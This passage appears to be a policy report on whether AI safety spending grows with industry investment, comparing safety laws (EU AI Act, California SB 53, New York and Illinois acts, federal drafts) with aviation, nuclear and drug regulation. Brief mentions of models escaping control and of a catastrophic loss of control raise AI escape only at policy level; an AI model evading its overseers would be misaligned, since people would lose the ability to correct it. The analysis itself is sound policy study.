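Epoch AI found that by October GLM-5.3, a follower's model, could also turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The leaders' head start therefore still gives defenders perhaps four to seven months to deal with flaws that nobody has made public, but it gives little protection once a fix is public. Finding flaws faster will also produce more fixes for organisations to install. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers would remain exposed for most of that year.

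The reply is weaker for biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than AISI's delay for cyber tasks. AISI warns against applying that delay to other abilities, so defenders against pathogens may not have the same amount of time. Controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA orders may work better than a stronger model, because they don't depend on which model the attacker uses.

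It is also unclear who would pay for the defence. Companies already buy protection against hackers, so cyber defence can grow with the market, but few customers would pay a developer to protect the public from another company's model. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to commission such work.

Defending others can also conflict with a leader's own caution. If a leader is six months ahead and delays its next model by six weeks to make it safer, it loses about a quarter of its lead unless the followers slow down too. And if a leader can't control its most advanced models, it can't safely use them to defend anyone.

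## Laws that tie safety duties to the size of a model or company

A law can force every developer above a certain size to do safety work, including followers that would otherwise skip it. Passing the law usually takes a campaign, but once it is in force, the spending it requires might grow with the industry without another campaign, depending on what the law ties the duty to.

The simplest design is a fixed duty above a threshold, such as publishing a safety plan every year. Another is a duty that costs more as the company grows, such as testing each new model. A law could also impose a levy or a spending share, which sets aside a percentage of revenue or of the research budget. Suppose each design costs a company with $500 million of revenue $20 million a year, and that the growing duty rises with the square root of revenue:

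| Company's revenue | Fixed duty | Growing duty | Spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $20 million (4%) | $20 million (4%) | $20 million (4%) |
| $5 billion | $20 million (0.4%) | $63 million (1.3%) | $200 million (4%) |
| $50 billion | $20 million (0.04%) | $200 million (0.4%) | $2 billion (4%) |

For one company, the exponent $a$ of required spending is 0 under the fixed duty, 0.5 under the growing duty and 1 under the spending share. Under a fixed duty, the industry's total required spending can still rise if more companies cross the threshold. But if investment rises tenfold and the number of companies covered only doubles, $a$ for the industry is about 0.3.

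### What the present laws make companies pay for

Four laws deal specifically with the most capable models:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (operations) | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | none | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | no | from 2028 |
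| Developers pay the regulator's costs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. This means paying for testers, security engineers and people to handle incidents. The duty to reduce risks should cost more to meet as models become more dangerous, if regulators enforce it, because the cost of reducing a risk isn't fixed.

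California's SB 53 requires less. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators and secures its model weights. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

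SB 53 sets no minimum amount for the safety work it requires. Each developer writes its own safety framework and can be fined for departing from it, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

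Illinois also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law and whether their internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial stake in the company and gives them access to the unredacted documents.

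Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what the state laws cost a large developer. As a rough guess, the audit would cost about $5 million if it took twenty specialists six months and each cost $500,000 a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion. The audit would take longer at a company with more models and staff, but almost certainly not a hundred times longer.

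The additional safety work may be smaller still, because the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, as California's legislature noted in SB 53. For them, the law mainly makes the frameworks harder to abandon. It should have more effect on a large developer that had published little, such as xAI.

### Fines and fees

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million for every large developer, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

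A larger fine doesn't necessarily buy more safety work. If the duty is to publish a document that costs $2 million, a threatened fine of $1.5 billion makes the company more likely to publish it, but the document still costs $2 million. A growing fine raises spending only if the law leaves open how much work is enough, as the EU's duty to reduce risks does. Suppose that doubling safety spending $S$ halves the chance of a fine $F$. Leaving out constants, the company's expected cost and its best choice are

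$$\frac{F}{S} + S, \qquad S = \sqrt{F}$$

If $F$ is a percentage of turnover, a company ten times larger spends 3.2 times as much, so $a$ is 0.5. If $F$ is fixed, $a$ is zero. The EU's law could therefore produce some automatic growth, but only if companies believe the regulator would impose fines near the maximum.

New York's AI safety bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law reduced these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Companies that operate without the required disclosure statement owe $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

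Those fees are the closest thing to a levy in current law. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers share the operating costs of the office that enforces the RAISE Act, and Illinois has a similar rule. The total depends on what the regulator spends, so growth in the industry's revenue doesn't raise it. If an office costs $10 million, five qualifying developers would pay an average of $2 million each, and ten would pay an average of $1 million.

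The fees make it easier for a regulator to expand because legislators don't have to find tax money for it, though they may still have to approve the spending. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new Frontier Model Division charge fees, but according to LegiPlex, the division could have used the money only when the legislature appropriated it.

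### How a compute threshold erodes

A threshold written as a number of operations covers a less and less complete set of dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A model that took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about as many as GPT-4, is above the EU's threshold. A year later another developer can match it with $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below. More generally, if a model took $C$ operations and the threshold is $T$, others can match the model without crossing the threshold after

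$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln 3} \text{ years}$$

For the GPT-4-sized model, that is less than eight months. For a model trained with five times the threshold amount, it is about a year and a half. In Epoch AI's figures, five open-weight models have already scored above GPT-4 with a quarter of its compute or less, and all five are under the EU's threshold, although GPT-4 is over it.

The leading developers meanwhile train with more compute every year, so more models cross the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that this could extend the law to developers it wasn't meant for. A developer that trains with $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations now, and uses five times as many each year, passes $10^{25}$ in about nine months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models if the aim is to regulate only the frontier, and can miss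 some if the aim is to regulate every model with a particular dangerous ability.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" still means a model at the frontier. Only the legislature can make the change. If the legislature raised the compute threshold fivefold a year to keep up with the leading models, and better methods made each operation three times as productive every year, the effective compute of the most capable exempt model would grow 15-fold a year. Raising the threshold would keep small companies exempt, but it would also exempt dangerous models sooner.

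The legislature foresaw part of this problem. It wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Passing that legislation would take another campaign. The EU is more flexible because the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

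The states' revenue threshold also exempts some capable developers. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, it will first exceed $500 million in 2028, and the company will become a large developer in January 2029 at the earliest. Until then, even if it trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, it would have only light duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a short report with the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would not face those fines.

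Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which sets out duties to test the most capable models, hire external evaluators and disclose incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The research-spending threshold would cover a company that had raised a lot of money but had little to sell, but it would still miss a company that spent less because it copied others' methods.

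### A third of the research budget

Requiring companies to spend a set share of their budgets on safety would avoid most of these problems, because the amount rises with the budget. In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

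"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for safety funding comparable to capability funding, and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. It also argued that the technical problems in safety were unlikely to resolve themselves as models became more capable, and that bigger training runs would not solve them. If that is right, research budgets have to be divided differently.

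Safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in the week it reported. Raising that share to a third would increase safety compute 5.5 times, from roughly $360 million a quarter to about $2 billion. Capability research's share would fall from 94 to 67 per cent. At Gan's elasticity of one half, capability research would slow by only about 16 per cent.

After the initial jump, $a$ would be 1. If required effort grows faster than investment, the jump delays a shortfall but doesn't prevent it. With $b = 1.5$, a 5.5-fold jump in safety effort makes up for a 30-fold rise in investment. Investment would take more than six years to rise that much if it grows by 72 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI found for capital spending, but two and a half years if it doubles every six months.

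Defining safety research would be much harder than choosing the fraction. A company with a $10 billion research budget might spend $600 million on work it calls safety and $3 billion on making its models follow instructions more reliably. By counting the second item as safety, it could raise its safety share from 6 to 36 per cent and comply without changing its research. The original proposal makes this easier because "ethical use" covers much product safety work. A narrower definition would leave less room for relabelling, but regulators would then have to decide which research matters most and revise their list as the problems changed.

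A company could also shrink the budget that the third applies to, for instance by moving capability researchers into a product division. An enforceable rule would need accounting standards for research time and compute, and auditors who could inspect internal records. The Illinois audit could eventually provide some of that access. For now, auditors check whether a company follows its framework and the law, and neither has to include a share of spending for safety.

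Even honest compliance could waste money. Companies that raised safety's share from 6 per cent to a third in one year would struggle to find enough experienced safety researchers and would push up their pay. A rule that raised the share by a few percentage points a year would leave time to train more people.

None of the four laws requires companies to devote a set share of their spending to safety, and neither do the reported terms of the federal bill that Anthropic has proposed. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) mentions proposals in Congress to tax AI companies heavily. Such a tax would make safety spending grow with the industry only if Congress also reserved a share of the tax revenue for safety.

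### Large firms and paperwork

Critics say that such laws protect big companies from smaller rivals. The table at the start of this section partly supports this. If a fixed duty costs a company with $500 million of revenue 4 per cent of its revenue, it costs a company a hundred times larger only 0.04 per cent. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have added to the suspicion. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

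The revenue threshold addresses much of this objection. Small companies are exempt from the expensive duties, and, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, businesses that only use or build on other companies' models aren't covered. Companies just above $500 million have the strongest complaint, because they take on the whole cost within a year or so. A spending share would be fairer to them because it takes the same percentage from every company.

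Technology groups also complain about different rules in different states, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. But the three state laws use the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, so one framework can probably serve for all of them. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and alerts the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt, meets the deadlines in all three.

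The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss, because a company could hire lawyers to write its framework and leave its safety team as it was. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives the usual reply, that audits make developers show they follow their documented processes. Audits can catch a company that never runs a test it promised, but they do little about a company that promised a weak test and ran it, because the auditor can truthfully report that the company complied.

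Written rules can still change what a company does, as Karnofsky believes Anthropic's own policy did for its defences against jailbreaks. But that policy set demanding goals, while the state laws let each developer choose its own. Publishing the frameworks may help, since outsiders can compare them and embarrass the company whose framework is weakest.

Some in the industry think audits go too far. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, told Roll Call that the audit and data-sharing rules in a federal draft could put trade secrets at risk. The Illinois law addresses this concern by letting developers require auditors to work on company premises and prohibit them from copying or removing documents. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, argues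 that the bill requires only the accountability that people already expect from other high-impact industries.

### What Washington might change

A federal law could strengthen the state rules or replace them with weaker ones. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. Federal officials would license the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would also block state laws on model development for three years.

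IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year. Because this sum is fixed, it would fall by four-fifths as a share of AI investment in three years if that investment keeps growing by 72 per cent a year.

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic has been circulating its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main terms. Developers would pay registered evaluators to assess them and their models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but only if the potential harm was as large as in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

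Unlike fixed fines, a government power to suspend models gives companies more reason for caution as their sales grow. In June, the U.S. government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If a model brings in $50 billion a year, a three-week suspension costs nearly $3 billion in sales. But this incentive weakens as the threshold for suspension rises. Mother Jones objects that, under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in the House.

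Anthropic's bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. Illinois's audits might then never begin. The federal evaluators would do a similar job, though, and would examine the models as well as compliance. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft, one of several before Congress.

Until Congress acts, federal policy depends largely on voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks. Trump described this as the companies policing themselves, the Associated Press reported. A company that dismissed its auditor would break the accord without violating any federal law.

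## What happened in aviation, nuclear power and medicines

Airlines, nuclear plants and drug companies have worked under safety laws for decades, and no charitable movement built up their safety staff as donors have built up AI safety. Their histories can therefore help show whether growth alone brings in safety effort. None of the three industries seems to have long-run public data on safety spending, so the evidence has to come from proxies, such as construction costs and the fees companies pay to regulators, and from the harm done per flight, reactor or drug.

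### Flying

Flying has become far safer while growing enormously. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the risk as passenger deaths per boarding. MIT News' *Study* gives his estimates for commercial flights worldwide:

| Period | Deaths per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
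| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers a year in the 1970s and four billion in 2017. The rates in the table imply about 1,100 deaths a year in the 1970s and about 500 a year for 2017's traffic at the 2008–17 risk, so deaths roughly halved while traffic rose tenfold. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) counts only seven deaths in accidents in 2017 itself.

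The risk per boarding fell 23-fold over the same period. If risk is inversely proportional to the adequacy ratio, $a$ was higher than $b$ by about 1.35. This difference doesn't determine $a$, because engines and instruments also improved for commercial reasons, which may have reduced the safety work each flight required. Barnett suggests a combination of causes for the fall in risk, including collision-warning systems, extensive training, and the work of two American agencies.

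One of these agencies, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot make rules. The other, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can order the owners of a type of aircraft to repair it, or write a rule for all airlines, so what investigators learn from one crash can lead to changes in thousands of aircraft.

Even in aviation, an accident doesn't always lead to a new rule unless somebody pushes for it, and some changes have needed Congress. In 1986 an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California, and a year later Congress required large airliners to carry collision-avoidance systems. In 2009 a commuter flight crashed near Buffalo, and the victims' families campaigned until Congress required co-pilots to have more experience.

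Deliberate targets may also have helped. In the late 1990s the FAA set out to cut the fatality rate on American passenger flights by 80 per cent by 2007. Barnett (2019) calculates that the risk per boarding fell by 98 per cent between 1994–96 and 2007–15, to 1 in 127 million. The Buffalo crash accounts for nearly all the deaths in the later period. A second crash like it would have doubled the rate, but the risk would still have fallen by more than 96 per cent.

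The improvement has not reached every country equally. In 2018–22, passengers in the least safe group of countries died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest group, MIT News reports. Barnett sorted the countries by their safety records, so some gap was inevitable, but a gap this large suggests that buying modern aircraft doesn't ensure the same standard of operation. The least safe group did roughly halve its risk.

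### Checkers on the manufacturer's payroll

Under a programme that Congress mandated, aircraft manufacturers' own employees do some of the work of certifying new airliners on the FAA's behalf. Safety staff can then grow automatically with the industry, because a company that designs more aircraft pays for more of these employees.

The checkers' supervisors work for the FAA, whose budget Congress sets, so supervision doesn't grow in the same way. If a manufacturer doubles its checkers and the FAA adds no supervisors, each checker gets half as much supervision. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing struggled to balance that job with their certification work. The audit also concluded that much work remained to fix the FAA's certification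 guidance and processes, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

The Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s, shows what this arrangement can miss. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the trouble, and the crew cut power to the part that MCAS was moving and landed safely. But the captain didn't record how they had regained control. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without that information and crashed.

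An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Airlines carried roughly 16 billion passengers from 2018 to 2022. At Barnett's rate, that means nearly 1,200 deaths, so a single design fault probably caused more than a quarter of them.

Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told Good Morning America, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died". The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were not independent enough of Boeing.

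The response was large. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, as recorded in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). A 2020 law lets the FAA impose bigger fines on manufacturers that pressure such employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

But oversight has remained weak. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test during the MAX's recertification. Four years after the new law, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes "not effective". The FAA has also yet to complete two of the 14 changes the inspector general recommended after the crashes. One is an updated rule for adding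 new technology to an old design, which is how the MAX's problems arose.

### The rising cost of a nuclear plant

In American nuclear power, safety effort per plant rose steeply, but the industry stopped growing. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied the construction costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total capacity doubled, the cost of building another unit of capacity rose 2.15-fold. If $x$ is the capacity built so far and $C$ the cost per unit, then

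$$C \propto x^{1.1}, \qquad \text{total spent so far} \propto x^{2.1}$$

If safety took a constant share of construction costs, total spending on it would have grown with an exponent of about 2.1, higher than any estimate for AI. Repeating a design did not lower construction costs either. In three of the four standard designs that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, the first plant cost the least.

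The share of the rise that came from safety requirements is harder to determine. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase for one standard design between 1976 and 1987. The causes listed in a 1988 government cost database were a proliferation of safety rules, constant redesign in response to them, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

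For a closer estimate, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. This cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and checks that slowed work on site, another 30 per cent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to workers getting less done for other reasons, such as missing tools.

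The 30 per cent figure is probably too low an estimate of the cost of safety. A newer design cools the reactor without relying on operators, which required a much thicker steel shell. If all the redesign counts as safety work, the figure rises to about 60 per cent. But the model covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost, so these figures may not apply to the whole plant.

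Not all of this spending is useful safety effort, either. If a crew waits two hours for an inspector, the wages are a cost of safety but prevent nothing unless the inspector finds a fault. Workers installed far less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979, just after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to interviews from the period, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management.

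Construction costs had been rising before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't explain the whole increase. After the accident, American companies started hardly any new plants for decades. Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote in 2020 that only two projects had begun since the 1990s, and that one had been abandoned after $9 billion of spending. Thirteen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy*, and 94 have licences today (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

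Safety effort therefore rose relative to the size of the nuclear industry partly because the industry stopped growing. This is a poor model for AI, where investment has been growing by about 72 per cent a year. The lack of growth may not even have made the public safer, because coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead, and their air pollution kills far more people per unit of power than nuclear plants do.

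No American plant has had a meltdown since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that we can infer little about the risk from this. About 100 reactors have run for 47 years, which makes 4,700 reactor-years. Even if the true risk were one meltdown in 1,600 reactor-years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. Operators and regulators therefore have to judge safety mostly by lesser events. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, finds improvement in both workers' safety and the calculated risk.

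### Plant owners who inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island also led plant owners to set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within about nine months and without a new law. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says they did so on the advice of a panel President Carter appointed, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the utilities' chief executives incorporated INPO before the panel published its final report.

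INPO reviews each plant and monitors its performance between reviews. It collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output, and owners can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). When INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an area for improvement. The utilities gave INPO ample authority to press its members for change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

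Owners had a financial reason to accept this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each reactor must help pay for a serious accident at any other reactor. The plant where the accident happened has $500 million of ordinary insurance, and beyond that, owners can owe up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. With 94 reactors, the shared pool is about $15 billion, and it grows in proportion to the number of reactors (an exponent of 1).

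Pooled liability gives a reactor owner a strong reason to check on the safety of other owners' plants, but little additional reason to run its own safely. If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, ordinary insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners would divide the other $9.5 billion, or about $101 million per reactor. However careless it had been, the owner of the damaged plant would pay no more per reactor into the pool than the other owners, although it would also lose the plant.

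Jack Devanney, a campaigner for nuclear power, argues that INPO exists because plant owners realised after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* confirms that plants must have insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. Devanney is a partisan source, but the dates fit his account. Congress created the shared liability in 1975, yet the owners set up nothing like INPO until an accident made the danger clear to them.

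But the pool has a limit. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, and American owners would not have to pay most of a bill that size. The externality described earlier therefore remains for the largest accidents.

The NRC also recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, charging roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor. As with New York's and Illinois's fees for AI developers, the total depends on the regulator's budget, not the industry's revenue.

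The amount of inspection is more closely tied to danger. The NRC gives every reactor a basic inspection programme, which takes thousands of hours, and adds more inspection as a plant's performance declines. If a plant's problems are serious or keep recurring, the NRC also expects the owner to commission an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, which the NRC then reviews. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

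Good safety results can weaken the case for the effort that helped produce them. In a 2026 paper, NRC staff asked for approval to make inspections more efficient and focus them on issues that matter more for safety, partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". They may be right that some inspections add little, but if a regulator cuts inspections because plants are doing well, it will learn only afterwards whether the inspections were the reason.

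### Drugs and the people who review them

American drug law has grown mainly in response to disasters. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and a year later Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Americans learned of this in the summer of 1962, and by October Congress had passed amendments requiring companies to prove in controlled trials that new drugs also worked.

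The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept thalidomide off the American market because of doubts about its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years pushing for a separate requirement, that drugs be proven to work, as part of an investigation into the drug industry. The thalidomide disaster won him the votes he needed.

The amendments also required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug. Before 1962, they could start selling it if the FDA hadn't objected within a set period. Companies now pay for trials of each new drug, so spending on trials grows at least in proportion to the number of drugs they develop.

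The cost per drug has risen too. Researchers at Tufts University put the cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1 billion in 2003 and $2.6 billion in 2016, both in 2013 dollars. These estimates rely on confidential company data and include spending on failed drugs and the cost of having money tied up for years. They also cover laboratory research and tests of whether a drug works, so only part of the increase is safety spending.

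The FDA's staff did not grow as fast as its workload, and by the late 1980s companies and patients were complaining of long delays. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency has to meet deadlines for 90 per cent of applications. Companies had good reason to agree, because each month of delay to a drug that will bring in $1 billion a year costs its maker about $83 million in sales. A fee of a few million dollars is worth paying if it saves even a week.

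The fees raised $760 million in the 2014 financial year, more than 60 per cent of what the FDA spent on reviewing drugs, according to an article carried by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group. This is perhaps the best example in any of the three industries of safety staff growing with commercial activity. But the money paid for decisions about new drugs, and for the first ten years the law did not let the FDA spend it on monitoring drugs for harm after approval.

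Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline. Those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Psychiatric Times reports that they were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have needed an advisory committee, which suggests that they weren't simply the difficult cases. The FDA prepared a rebuttal.

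Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992 are less clear. Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014) reports that a study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009 found more safety warnings and withdrawals after the law, but doctors and the FDA may have become better at noticing harm. The FDA's own figures showed the withdrawal rate rising slightly above its earlier level, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA*, while the economist Ernst Berndt and his colleagues found no change. Such results are unreliable because so few drugs are withdrawn. If each of 300 drugs had a 3 per cent chance of withdrawal, the expected number of withdrawals would be nine, but chance alone could easily make it six or twelve.

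Carpenter criticized the deadlines, not the fees. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve under a more flexible system that relied more on "stable growth in FDA resources". His team thought the fees might have sped up reviews with fewer problems if Congress had simply used them to hire more scientists. That might well be true, but the companies had agreed to pay for faster decisions and would have had less reason to pay without deadlines.

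### Accidents, laws and commerce

The three histories compare as follows:

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of activity | Ten times as many passengers since the 1970s | Rapid building, then hardly any for decades | About 21 new drugs a year, 1975–2009 |
| Growth of safety effort | Checkers paid by manufacturers, weaker oversight by the FAA | Much higher cost per plant | Higher cost per drug, more reviewers |
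| Main links between them | Crash investigations that lead to rules | Shared liability and mutual inspection | Approval before sale, user fees |
| Harm | Deaths per boarding down 39-fold | No meltdown since 1979, too few to measure a trend | No clear trend in withdrawals |

Accidents came before most of the big increases in safety effort, but they were rarely the only cause. The victims' families after the Buffalo crash and Senator Kefauver before thalidomide were campaigning for particular laws. The nuclear owners acted without a new law, but only after they learned from an accident what an existing law could cost them. None of these causes arose simply because the industry had become large.

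Commercial incentives did more for safety where the people at risk were also the customers. In the 1920s, American aviation companies asked for federal regulation because they thought frightened passengers would stay away. Drug companies paid for reviewers because they could not sell a new drug without the regulator's decision. Both industries expected safety rules or safety staff to bring in revenue.

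The delay between accident and response was often short. Drug law changed within months of the thalidomide news reaching Americans, and the nuclear industry set up INPO about nine months after Three Mile Island. Congress passed the aircraft certification law 26 months after the first MAX crash. AI investment growing at 72 per cent a year would more than triple in that time. Putting a rule into practice takes longer. After 1962 the FDA had to review whether thousands of older drugs worked, and the review lasted into the 1980s.

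The links that lasted mostly depended on routine, recurring business events, such as a new drug application or the renewal of a plant's insurance, so they did not require another accident or vote each time. But a link can last and still work poorly. Delegation kept supplying Boeing with checkers but did not make them independent, and PDUFA kept supplying reviewers while adding pressure to finish quickly.

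### How far the comparison applies to AI

Aviation became safer by learning from many accidents, most of which killed no more than a few hundred people. When an industry has 40 serious accidents a year, regulators can tell within a year or two whether a change has halved them, but with one accident every 20 years, that could take longer than a lifetime. AI already has many small failures, and the break-ins of 2026 led companies to move staff into security. But a catastrophic loss of control might be the first accident of its kind and might leave no regulator to learn from it.

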